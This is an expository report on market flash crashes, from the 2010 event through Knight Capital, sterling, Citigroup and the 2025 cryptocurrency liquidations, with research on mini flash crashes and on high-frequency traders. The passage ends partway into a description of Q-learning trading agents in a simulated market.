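The events of 6 May are a very clear case of prices decoupling from fundamentals. No news about American companies can explain why the E-mini lost 5% in under five minutes and regained it in about 20, and Accenture was worth far more than the penny a share at which it traded at 2:47. But not all of the day's fall was an error. The Dow closed about 348 points down, roughly a third of its loss at the low, and worries about Greek debt plausibly explain that part.

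The evidence on profit decoupling is less direct. Kirilenko and colleagues show that fast firms kept trading just ahead of price changes while prices were badly wrong, which suggests that the firms weren't relying on estimates of value, but they don't report what the firms earned that day. Knowing roughly what American companies were worth was very profitable for anyone with the nerve and money to act on it. Traders who judged that the index was worth more than 1,056 and bought near the low made about 5% within half an hour, while the fund company lost heavily by using a program that ignored price.

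Whether people lost control depends on the part of the event. Nobody could have followed the last 14 seconds before the pause, and the exchange's software stopped trading automatically. But the fund company's program ran for about 20 minutes, long enough for someone to stop it or set a minimum price. People at many other firms did intervene, by keeping their trading systems switched off until they understood what was happening. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it removed buyers just as small investors' stop orders arrived.

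The crash showed that such an event is possible even in the most heavily traded share index future in the United States, but one case is not enough to estimate how often to expect another, or to tell whether computers have made such events more common than they were when people did the trading. Its causes are also hard to separate, because a nervous market, a badly designed order, fast firms with small limits and inconsistent exchange rules all coincided that afternoon. The closest comparison is the fund company's earlier sale of 75,000 contracts, which took more than five hours and is not remembered for a crash. Both the method of selling and the state of the market were different, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

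## Large market disruptions since 2010

Regulators, central banks and researchers have reconstructed several later disruptions in enough detail to compare them with the 2010 crash. In some, many firms' programs reacted to the same price moves, while in others one firm's software sent unintended orders.

| Event | Trigger | Size | Duration | What ended it | Losses and after-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
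| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Faulty software installation | Moves of over 10% in 37 stocks | 45 minutes | Knight stopped sending orders | Over $460 million for Knight |
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | None found | Ten-year yield down 0.16 points, then back up | 12 minutes | Unknown | Liquidity weak for about a week |
| US shares and funds, 24 August 2015 | Fears about China's economy | Largest index fund down 7.8% | About 10 minutes for that fund, longer for others | Buyers returned as more shares opened | Borne by investors who sold near the lows |
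| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | None confirmed | Down 9% against the dollar | Under 10 minutes at its worst | Forced selling probably ran out | None material at systemically important institutions |
| European shares, 2 May 2022 | Trader's typing error | Index down just over 4% | 14 minutes of selling | The trader cancelled the order | $48 million for Citigroup, plus £61.6 million in fines |
| Cryptocurrencies, 10–11 October 2025 | US tariff announcement | Over $19 billion of positions closed by force | Within 24 hours | Not established | Traders' losses; Binance offered about $600 million in compensation |

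### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital was an American broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account of its failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now send orders indefinitely if switched on.

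In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check, so nobody noticed the mistake. The setting started the new function on those seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

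On 1 August, orders with this setting began to reach the eighth server. If a customer wanted 100 shares, the router could buy 100, fail to record the purchase, and keep buying. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. This left Knight with net long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

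Knight's staff had several chances to catch the fault. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled" to a group of employees. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit and fell behind in heavy trading. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where each one had come from.

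The technology team searched for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old code on all eight, so more customer orders activated Power Peg. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight was doing over half of the trading. Knight's orders contained no information about the companies, so this is a clear case of price decoupling. Knight also failed to control its own software. Other firms' programs may have added to the price moves, but the router would have kept buying and selling without them. Speed made the error expensive, but 45 minutes was long enough for someone to switch the router off.

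The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, and the SEC later fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

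### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

No single firm's mistake explains the disruption in the US government bond market on 15 October 2014. Staff from the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC examined confidential trading records for their joint report, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015).

A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at the current price, so yields fall when prices rise. At 8:30 that morning, the government published slightly disappointing retail sales figures. Past reactions suggested that the ten-year yield would fall by about 0.02 percentage points, but it fell much further. An hour later, without any news, it dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in just over six minutes, then rose back to 1.99% in the next five.

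The price rose and fell by roughly 1.4%, which would be modest for a share but was extraordinary for the world's most liquid government bond market. Over the whole day, the yield ranged over 0.37 percentage points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, all of which had important news.

Principal trading firms did 73.5% of the trading in ten-year notes on the main electronic platforms while the price was rising. Banks widened their spreads and for a time offered almost nothing for sale. The trading firms kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller quantities, and this accounted for most of the decline in the order book. The quantity on offer fell to about a fifth of its usual level for that time of day.

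As a group, the trading firms ended the 12 minutes with almost the same position they started with. They sold bonds to buyers who accepted their offers, and bought similar amounts by accepting other traders' offers. The investigators found that most of the buying enlarged positions that individual algorithms already held, rather than replacing bonds they had just sold, as a market maker's buying might. Some programs were therefore pushing the price up while others offered bonds for sale. Those offers probably explain why the price moved continuously, without large jumps between trades.

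The investigators found no single cause, and no unusually large order during those minutes that could have started the move. Heavy trading by algorithms doesn't prove that they caused it, because principal trading firms also did more than half of the trading on ordinary days. People had time to react, and some firms switched off their automated quotes and traded by hand or by phone. This protected the firms but may have made it harder for others to trade.

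### Shares that opened late and funds that lost their bearings

On Monday 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower because investors feared a severe slowdown in China, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. SPY, the index fund that Budish and colleagues had compared with the E-mini, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35, recovered past its opening price by 9:40 and closed 4.2% down. These figures come from an SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

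The NYSE still used people to help open trading on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, although investors could trade the others elsewhere. The official index used prices from each stock's main exchange, so a stock that hadn't opened on the NYSE still counted at Friday's price. If half of an index is down 10% and the other half hasn't opened, the index shows a fall of only 5%.

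This mattered because a 7% fall in the official index would have paused all US share trading for 15 minutes. The index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, so the pause didn't happen, even though the shares that SPY held had fallen by 8% at current prices.

Some other exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of assets but trade like a single share, did much worse than SPY. Three large funds track the S&P 500, and two of them stayed fairly close to the price of the E-mini. The third, IVV, traded at extreme prices, and its exchange paused trading in it twice. Between the pauses its spread reached more than 250 times its normal width, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). News about the companies in the index can't explain the difference, because all three funds track the same companies. This is unusually direct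 evidence of price decoupling, because it doesn't require an estimate of what the companies were worth.

In the minutes after 9:30, the quantity of exchange-traded products on offer near the best prices was more than 90% below normal. Many sellers still used market orders, and the SEC found that these orders helped push prices down, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. Exchanges paused trading in 327 of these products more than 1,000 times in total, under rules that regulators introduced after the 2010 crash.

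The pauses were concentrated in less heavily traded funds. Of the 462 funds in the Cornerstone data, 90 had at least one pause, including only one of the 48 most heavily traded. One fund had 11 pauses. Funds with more pauses also had wider spreads, which could mean that the pauses drove market makers away or that the exchanges paused the funds already in the most trouble. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes an industry figure who wanted fewer pauses so that supply and demand could work normally, but respondents to his own survey did not agree on how to change the rules.

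### Sterling's fall after midnight

The fall in the pound on 7 October 2016 was much faster. It began at 00:07:03 British time, outside London trading hours, when few of the traders at work specialized in sterling. The pound was then worth $1.26. Eight seconds later, after sales of about £252 million on one of the main platforms, it was below $1.25. It reached $1.1491 at 00:07:41, a fall of almost 9% in 38 seconds. The BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) gives this timeline, based on analysis by the Bank of England.

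Early reports blamed a *Financial Times* article in which the French president demanded tough negotiations over Brexit. The newspaper published it ten seconds after the fall began, so the article can't have started the selling, though it may have added to it. Other outlets had already reported his comments that evening. Traders suggested a mistyped order and deliberate manipulation, among other triggers, but produced no firm evidence for any of them.

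The later selling is easier to explain. Banks that trade currency options, contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate, offset their risk by buying and selling the currency itself. Many of them would have needed to sell more pounds that night as the pound fell. Their programs sometimes do this automatically, regardless of how few buyers there are. Customers had also left stop orders with their dealers.

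The Bank of England estimated from records of the 12 most active dealers that a fall of this size could have required about £3.5 billion of such selling. Just over £2 billion traded on the two platforms in the data during the ten minutes around the fall. Dealers had some discretion and probably didn't make all of these sales. But the estimate levels off at about the exchange rate where the pound stopped falling, which suggests that the market steadied when the forced sellers had finished.

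A trading pause seems to have worked less well here than in 2010. At 00:07:15 the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in sterling for ten seconds. Trading continued on other platforms. Within 19 seconds the pound had dropped from $1.24 to $1.20, and several of those platforms had no standing offers to buy it. Some market-making programs relied on the Chicago price, so the pause may have made it harder for them to quote. The BIS couldn't separate this effect from the effect of the price fall, which would have deterred market makers anyway.

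Some firms stayed out of the market for as long as 30 minutes, often because a manager had to approve the restart. Staff on duty overnight tended to have lower risk limits and less experience of sterling. By about 00:20 the pound had settled 2.2% below its starting level. No person could realistically have understood and stopped what happened in the first 38 seconds, so this is a much stronger case of control decoupling than Knight Capital. People did, however, influence how long the recovery took.

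### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units, each worth more than $7,600, instead of the box for dollars. This created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Two British regulators reconstructed the incident in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

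The trader checked the order's value, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one for each unit and the box the trader looked at showed minus 58 million. Other boxes on the same screen showed the correct total. The software then displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible, and let the trader dismiss any that weren't absolute limits without reading them.

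Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell in small pieces over the rest of the day, following the usual pattern of trading volume. Like the fund company's program in 2010, this kind of algorithm sells without checking whether the price is reasonable. Further controls suspended orders worth $163 billion, but the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled what was left.

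An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start. The notices state only that the fall coincided with Citigroup's selling. They don't measure how much of it came from other traders selling in response, though at least part of it probably did. A public holiday in Britain that day may also have reduced the number of buyers.

Citigroup's monitoring staff missed the error. The team that normally monitored the algorithm was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts. While the algorithm was executing Citigroup's sell orders, that desk was searching the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after it was over.

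The trader found the mistake by accident at 9:07, while checking a junior colleague's work. The risk system should have shown a holding of about $1 billion, but it showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total size of such orders since 2013, and the same limit in London would have stopped this one before any of it reached an exchange.

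### Forced sales of cryptocurrency

The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025 began on 10 October, when the US government unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of traders' positions within 24 hours, the largest one-day total on record, and Bitcoin fell 18% from its all-time high, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026).

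Many of the traders had bought with borrowed money. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to control $10,000 of Bitcoin. A 10% fall would use up the $1,000, so the exchange's software sells the position before the price falls that far. This sale pushes the price down a little more, which may trigger another forced sale. The $19 billion is the total size of the positions closed, which is much larger than what traders had put up for them.

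If the price falls 12% before the software can sell, the trader has lost $1,200 but put up only $1,000. The exchange normally covers the missing $200 from an insurance fund. If that fund is empty, the exchange can use auto-deleveraging, which means closing the positions of traders who bet on a fall and paying them less than they had won. This lets the exchange stay solvent, but it takes part of some traders' profits and may leave others without a hedge they were relying on.

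*Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes 10–11 October as the largest use of this procedure so far, with several exchanges running out of insurance money and using the procedure at the same time. According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), the day's total on one of them, Hyperliquid, was about $2.05 billion, and many accounts there lost part or all of their positions within five minutes. Hyperliquid later lost nearly half of its outstanding contracts, while Binance, the largest exchange, recovered. Some critics blamed this loss on Hyperliquid's aggressive use of the procedure.

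In its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, Binance acknowledged brief technical failures after 21:18 UTC and said that some assets had lost their intended link to the value of other assets. It offered customers around $600 million in compensation. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusation that Binance was responsible for the crash "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

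The timing gives him some support. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the crash to 20:50, almost half an hour before the failures that Binance admits, though those failures could still have made the crash worse. The same paper puts the branching ratio of the forced sales below 1, so they could amplify the original shock but would eventually have died out by themselves.

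The paper also compares this crash with six earlier ones and finds that the shape of the price movement is an unreliable guide to the cause. The crashes of April and October 2025 both followed tariff announcements, but only the October price movement looks like a response to outside news. The April movement looks like that of a crash that built up inside the market.

None of this required artificial intelligence, because a forced sale follows a fixed rule about how much money a trader has left, whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent opened the position. Blaming AI bots would require evidence that they sold first or took on more debt than other traders. Public data are poorly suited to providing that evidence. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance no longer publishes records of individual forced sales, so the paper's analysis had to infer them from other figures.

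### How the disruptions started and spread

News set off the falls of August 2015 and October 2025, and employees' mistakes set off the disruptions at Knight Capital and Citigroup. Investigators couldn't establish what started the moves in Treasuries and sterling. Software therefore wasn't clearly the original cause of any of the six, although the mistake at Knight happened while a technician was installing software.

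Automated reactions better explain how the disruptions grew. The evidence is strongest for sterling and cryptocurrencies, where rules forced traders to sell because the price had already fallen. Such rules have the same effect as the trend followers in Kurth and colleagues' model. Market orders contributed to the August 2015 disruption, but so did a slow manual opening and an index that used old prices. In the Treasury market, the records show which firms were trading but not why the price turned.

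Forced selling, through stop orders and sales by indebted investors, is much older than electronic markets, and the BIS points out that prices also jumped when people traded by voice. But it saw sterling's fall as one of a series of such episodes that had spread to a broader range of fast electronic markets, including some whose size used to protect them.

The six cases leave out near misses, because investigators choose events that have already done visible damage. If Citigroup had applied its New York limit in London, probably few people outside the bank would have heard of the $444 billion order.

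## Price crashes that end within two seconds

Officials seldom investigate price moves that do no lasting damage, but researchers can find them by searching trading records. On 4 November 2009, shares in Ambac, an American bond insurer, fell 14% in 25 milliseconds. On 1 October 2010, shares in the computer maker Super Micro rose 26%, also in 25 milliseconds. Most researchers use the definition of a mini flash crash written by Nanex, a market data company that studied the 2010 flash crash. The price has to move in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. Sudden rises, or spikes, also count.

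*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) applied this definition to American share prices from 2006 to early 2011 and found 18,520 events, about 14 per trading day. Nobody can notice and stop a fall that lasts 25 milliseconds, so these events are extreme cases of control decoupling. Whether trading programs cause them is more disputed.

### A change near the limit of human reactions

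Johnson and colleagues compared the length of the events with the speed of human thought. They cite research in which a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that the king is in checkmate. An ordinary person takes about a second to notice a signal and act on it.

They then tested whether the sizes of the events followed a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Price moves over longer periods usually follow one. Events that lasted more than a second fitted a power law very well, but the fit broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. Shorter events were also much more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000.

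Johnson and colleagues interpret the change as a boundary between a market where people and machines set prices together and, below the threshold, one where machines set them alone. They suggest that the threshold is lower for crashes than for spikes because most investors own shares and react to a fall as fast as they can. But Laly and Petitjean, who reviewed research on these events, found that crashes last longer than spikes on average, so these quick reactions don't seem to end crashes any sooner.

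The test is weaker than it looks because events lasting more than a second are relatively scarce, and a small sample makes it hard to rule out a power law even if the true pattern is different. Johnson and colleagues report that other statistical measures show the same change, which strengthens the evidence that it is real, but a change in the sizes doesn't establish what caused it.

A person can also cause an event that is faster than human reactions, because the decision is made before the event begins. If someone clicks once to sell a large number of shares, the exchange's computer matches the order with one waiting buy order after another and may produce twenty trades at falling prices within a few milliseconds.

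### Crowding into the same strategies

Johnson and colleagues explain the change with a model of $N$ agents, which can be people or programs, competing for a limited resource. All of them see whether each of the last $m$ price moves was up or down. If $m$ is 3, there are eight possible histories. A strategy is a rule for whether to buy or sell after each history. Every agent has several strategies, keeps track of how well each would have worked recently, and uses the best one. An agent stays out of the market if none of its strategies has done well enough.

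The model has $2^{m+1}$ different strategies. When there are many more strategies than agents, few agents share one, and their orders largely cancel out. When there are fewer strategies than agents, groups of agents use the same strategy and buy or sell together without planning to.

If each agent has two strategies and nearly all agents trade at every step, the standard deviation of price moves in the crowded market lies between these two values:

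$$\sigma_{low}=\frac{N}{\sqrt{3}}\,2^{-(m+1)/2}\sqrt{1-2^{-2(m+1)}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma_{high}=\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{low}$$

In the uncrowded market it is approximately

$$\sigma=\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{N}{2^{m+1}}}$$

If agents tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{N}$, because most of their choices would cancel out.

| Agents ($N$) | Past moves used ($m$) | Strategies | Standard deviation in the model | Standard deviation with coin-tossers |
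|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 9 | 1,024 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 101 | 3 | 16 | 14.5 to 20.6 | 10.0 |
| 1,010 | 3 | 16 | 145 to 206 | 31.8 |

With 1,024 strategies, the agents move the price slightly less than traders who decide by coin toss would. With 16 strategies, about six agents share each one on average, and the price moves one and a half to two times as much. The difference widens in a bigger market, because ten times as many agents crowded into a few strategies move the price ten times as far, while ten times as many coin-tossers move it only about three times as far.

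The model can also produce a crash and a rebound without any news. Suppose the most popular strategies call for selling after three falls in a row. The agents sell and the price falls again, so the last three moves are again falls and the agents keep selling. The length of the run depends on how strongly past results favor selling after three falls. If each step takes two milliseconds, a run of 20 steps lasts 40 milliseconds. The price may later rebound in the same way if the popular strategies call for buying after three rises.

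Johnson and colleagues link crowding to very short times by assuming that a program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple and can't use much past information. This is reasonable, given how little calculation the fastest trading chips can do. But they didn't measure $N$ or $m$ in any real market. The model correctly implies that large moves are more common at short times and don't follow a power law there, but neither pattern is specific to crowding. A sharper test would be to predict, before a particular crash happens, how long it will last. They suggested this test but left it for future work.

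### Sweep orders and divided markets

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, found a simpler explanation in American share-trading rules. The same share trades on many exchanges, and a regulation forbids an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. But the regulation protects only the best price on each exchange, not the offers behind it.

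A trader in a hurry can satisfy the regulation with intermarket sweep orders. The trader sends every exchange showing the best price an order large enough to use up the shares available there at that price, and sends the rest to a single exchange, which can fill it without checking prices elsewhere.

Suppose exchange A has offers to buy 100 shares at every cent from $20.00 down to $19.80, while exchange B has offers to buy 100 at $20.00 and 5,000 at $19.99. A trader with 2,200 shares to sell sends 100 to B and 2,100 to A. On A, the price drops 1% in 20 steps within milliseconds, which meets Nanex's definition, although B still has a buyer for 5,000 shares at $19.99. The trader receives $190 less than it would have by selling at the best prices available across both exchanges, but doesn't have to wait or risk that the buyer on B will cancel.

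Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four turbulent months, September to November 2008 and May 2010. On average, the price moved 2.45% over 19 trades in 413 milliseconds. They attributed 68% of the events to sweep orders. In one case, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered, and 57 of the 58 trades were coded as sweep orders. Another 5% of the events occurred when an exchange sent part of an ordinary order elsewhere, as the regulation required, and then filled the rest from its own thin order book. The remaining 28% fitted neither pattern.

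This evidence is more direct than a fit between a model and a distribution, because the code appears in the trading record. Sweep orders accounted for 87% of the trades in the events, compared with 32% of trading volume on the day of the 2010 crash, according to a study that Golub and colleagues cite. But they chose the months with the most events, so the proportions may differ in calmer times.

Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a faulty regulation was responsible, because price spikes were about as common as crashes. That is a good argument against blaming a rule that applies only to falling prices, but not against blaming sweep orders, which can push prices up just as easily.

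Golub and colleagues also suspected high-frequency firms, because the events are very fast and only brokers and traders with special access can send sweep orders. Their data don't identify the traders, though, and brokers also send orders for slower customers. The regulation explains how one order can move a price so far on one exchange, but not who sent the order or why.

A half-second price move also made trading more expensive for at least the next minute, long enough to affect an ordinary investor. The spread across all exchanges combined averaged 0.24% of the share price in the minute before an event and 0.58% in the minute after.

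### Single orders and empty order books

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, tested the crowding explanation by checking whether prices moved in many small steps or one big one. Only programs could send a rapid series of small orders, but anybody can send a large order. They found 5,529 events in the shares of S&P 500 companies during 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes, the best quote jumped by at least 0.5% in one step. In 40% of the crashes and 45% of the spikes, a single step alone met the 0.8% requirement.

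Braun and colleagues concluded in their preprint that most events were not primarily due to high-frequency trading. In the version published in 2018, they claimed only that the events are "not necessarily due to feedbacks" in such trading. The evidence supports this weaker claim better, because a program can also send a large order. The timestamps were also accurate only to the second, so what looked like one big step may sometimes have been several orders, or traders canceling their offers.

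Some crashes also happened within the same second. At 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, there were eight in the shares of six energy companies. A program selling a basket of energy shares could explain this, as could many programs reacting to the same fall in the oil price, but one careless order in one share could not.

Gaps in the order book help to explain which shares are vulnerable. In 2008 there were 124 events in Goldman Sachs shares but only nine in Apple's. Apple's order book had offers at nearly every price, while Goldman's had many empty price levels, so an order of the same size moved Goldman's price further. Financial companies had the most events in both this study and the one by Johnson and colleagues. Johnson and colleagues compared the events to tiny cracks that appear before a structure fails and suggested a link with the financial crisis. A less dramatic explanation is that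 bank shares were extremely volatile at the time, so more of their price moves exceeded the fixed 0.8% threshold.

Henrichs and colleagues studied 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. But 492 of the 2021 events fell on one day, 28 January, and 444 of those were in American Airlines. During a short squeeze that week, traders who had bet on falling prices had to buy shares to limit their losses. Without that day, the 2021 total is 969, still 84% more than in 2014, although only 81 of the stocks were in both samples.

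There were about 5.8 mini flash crashes per company per year in 2007–2008, 5.3 in 2014 and 14.6 in 2021, or 9.7 in 2021 without 28 January. The samples aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that these crashes increased steadily as machines took over trading, or that they went away.

Henrichs and colleagues attribute the events to gaps in liquidity. The spread tended to widen before an event started, and the biggest jumps in the quotes happened when few shares had traded. Events clustered just after the market opened at 9:30 and after it closed at 4:00, when many traders cancel their offers. In their account, canceled offers leave a gap in the order book, so the next market order fills at a price far from the last one. Similarly, Golub and colleagues had found that in 38% of their events, traders canceled the best displayed offer before the public feed could show that it was gone.

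Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter whether high-frequency firms, other programs or people are responsible, since all of them can cancel offers and send market orders. That conclusion goes further than their data allow. If fast firms had posted most of the missing offers and withdrew them together, the gap would itself result from similar programs making the same decision. The liquidity explanation describes the market's condition just before the crash, and crowding could be one cause of that condition.

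Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of mini flash crashes had almost fully reversed after a single trade, which is hard to explain by a change in the company's value. But fewer than 40% had reversed completely within 100 trades, and about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the move. Some of these lasting price changes may have been justified, so mini flash crashes may not all be examples of price decoupling.

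### Why anonymous records can't identify the cause

Different events could leave almost identical prices, quantities and times in the public record. Suppose the record shows 21 trades in a tenth of a second, at prices from $20.00 down to $19.80. A fund manager may have sold 2,100 shares with one click, or a broker's program may have sent a sweep order for a customer. Or 21 programs may have sold 100 shares each, either because they were following the same strategy or because each reacted to the sale before it.

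The code for sweep orders narrows the possibilities a little, but it doesn't show how many traders were involved. Johnson and colleagues say that choosing between explanations may require data on who made the trades. If a single account did all the selling, crowding among sellers couldn't be the cause. If many accounts sold, researchers would still need precise times for every order to tell whether the sellers had responded to one another or to a shared signal. Aquilina and colleagues used such times to identify races in London. The data would also have to include canceled offers, since the crowding may have been among the buyers who withdrew.

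### How fast firms trade during extreme moves

Some exchange data separate high-frequency firms from other traders. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) used the same Nasdaq records of 26 such firms as the earlier research on pricing errors. It divided two years of trading in 40 large stocks into 45.2 million ten-second intervals and selected the 0.1% with the largest price changes after adjusting for market-wide movements. The full analysis is also a chapter of co-author Sokolov's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017).

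In the average extreme interval, high-frequency firms traded 2,296 shares in the direction of the price move by taking other traders' offers, and 2,539 against it through offers they had posted themselves. They therefore traded a net 243 shares against the move. In the ten seconds before the move, they also tended to trade against its eventual direction, which is evidence that they didn't start it.

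The small average combines two opposite patterns. When only one stock had an extreme move, the fast firms traded a net 1,296 shares against it, which steadied the price. When two or more stocks moved at once, as in 57% of the events, the firms traded a net 549 shares per stock in the direction of the move, which added to the pressure. The researchers suspect that risk limits are responsible, because a firm that buys from sellers in ten stocks at once can build up a dangerous position even if it buys little of each.

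Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, studied simultaneous price jumps in 300 Nasdaq stocks between 2017 and 2020. When only a few stocks jumped together, they were mostly hard to trade, but when more than about five did, they often included very liquid ones such as Apple and Microsoft. Turiel and Aste suggest that traders active in many stocks may withdraw from all of them at once. Their data are minute by minute and don't identify traders, so this remains a conjecture.

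Ten seconds is also much longer than a mini flash crash. If a fast firm sells 500 shares during a half-second crash and buys 800 during the recovery, it has bought a net 300 shares over the ten seconds and appears to have steadied the price, even though its selling made the crash worse. The average move in the ten-second study was only 0.48%, less than Nanex's definition requires.

Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, used the sequence of price changes instead of fixed intervals to find exactly when each event began and ended. They too found no evidence that high-frequency firms set off the events, but during the events the firms' trading increased the imbalance in the direction of the price move. In *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, an earlier working paper on 74 Nasdaq stocks, Desagre,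 Laly and colleagues (2019) had described the firms' behavior in 1.5-second crashes as ambiguous. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025) warn that the method of picking out events critically affects the result.

Results also depend on which firms are labeled high-frequency traders. Nasdaq's list covers independent trading firms but not the fast trading desks of investment banks. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) uses data that label both groups in 37 French stocks in 2013. Banks with high-frequency operations made 61% of all trades in those stocks, and independent firms made 21%. Across 148 flash crashes, the study found that fast trading by the banks and their clients started most of the falls, market makers then made them worse, and slower traders did the buying. These crashes typically took minutes, so the finding may not apply to crashes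 that end within two seconds, but it shows how leaving out the banks could make fast trading look less harmful.

A study by the FCA, the British regulator, found that the likeliest contributors to mini flash crashes were brokers that give their clients direct access to the market, according to Markets Media's *HFTs Not to Blame for 'Flash Crashes'?* (2018). A simple split between fast and slow firms would miss this group. The client might be a person placing one large order, a fund's program for splitting up trades, or a fast trader using the broker's connection. Even a record that names the broker may therefore not show whether a person or a program decided to trade.

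## Experiments with traders that learn by trial and error

In a simulated market, researchers know who sent every order and can run the same market thousands of times with one thing changed. The most detailed experiments with learning traders use Q-learning, the simple form of reinforcement learning that Goldstein studies.

### How Q-learning works

The agent's table of estimated payoffs has a row for each market situation, or state, $s$, and a column for each action, $x$. The entry $Q(s,x)$ estimates the total profit, now and later, from that action in that state. After each trade the agent updates one entry:

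$$Q_{new}(s,x)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{old}(s,x)+\alpha\left[\pi+\rho\,\max_{x'}Q_{old}(s',x')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the agent has just made, $s'$ is its next state, and the term with "max" is the highest entry in that state's row. The discount factor $\rho$ sets how much the next period counts compared with this one, and $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience.

Suppose the entry for buying 300 shares in some state is $340. The agent buys them, makes $18, and moves to a state whose best entry is $350. If $\rho$ is 0.95 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the new entry is $0.99\times340+0.01\times(18+0.95\times350)$, or about $340.11. Every other entry stays the same, so the agent learns nothing about what a different order would have earned.

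An agent that always chose the action with the highest entry might never try a better action that it had underrated. Q-learning agents therefore sometimes explore by picking an action at random, instead of exploiting what they have learned. In the trading experiments below, agents always explore at first, and their probability of exploring at a given asset value halves with about every 1.4 million encounters with that value.

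### Two informed agents in a simulated market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning agents, usually two, into a market with three other kinds of participant. In each period a new asset trades and then expires. The agents know what it will pay. Noise traders buy and sell at random. "Information-insensitive" investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, regardless of the news. A market maker sees the combined orders of the agents and noise traders, but not who sent them, and sets a price to limit both its holdings and its pricing errors.

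Each agent sees the current asset's value and the previous period's price and value. It has no information about who else is trading or how the market maker sets prices, and it can't send messages to the other agent. Its table covers 3,100 states and 15 possible order sizes, for a total of 46,500 entries.

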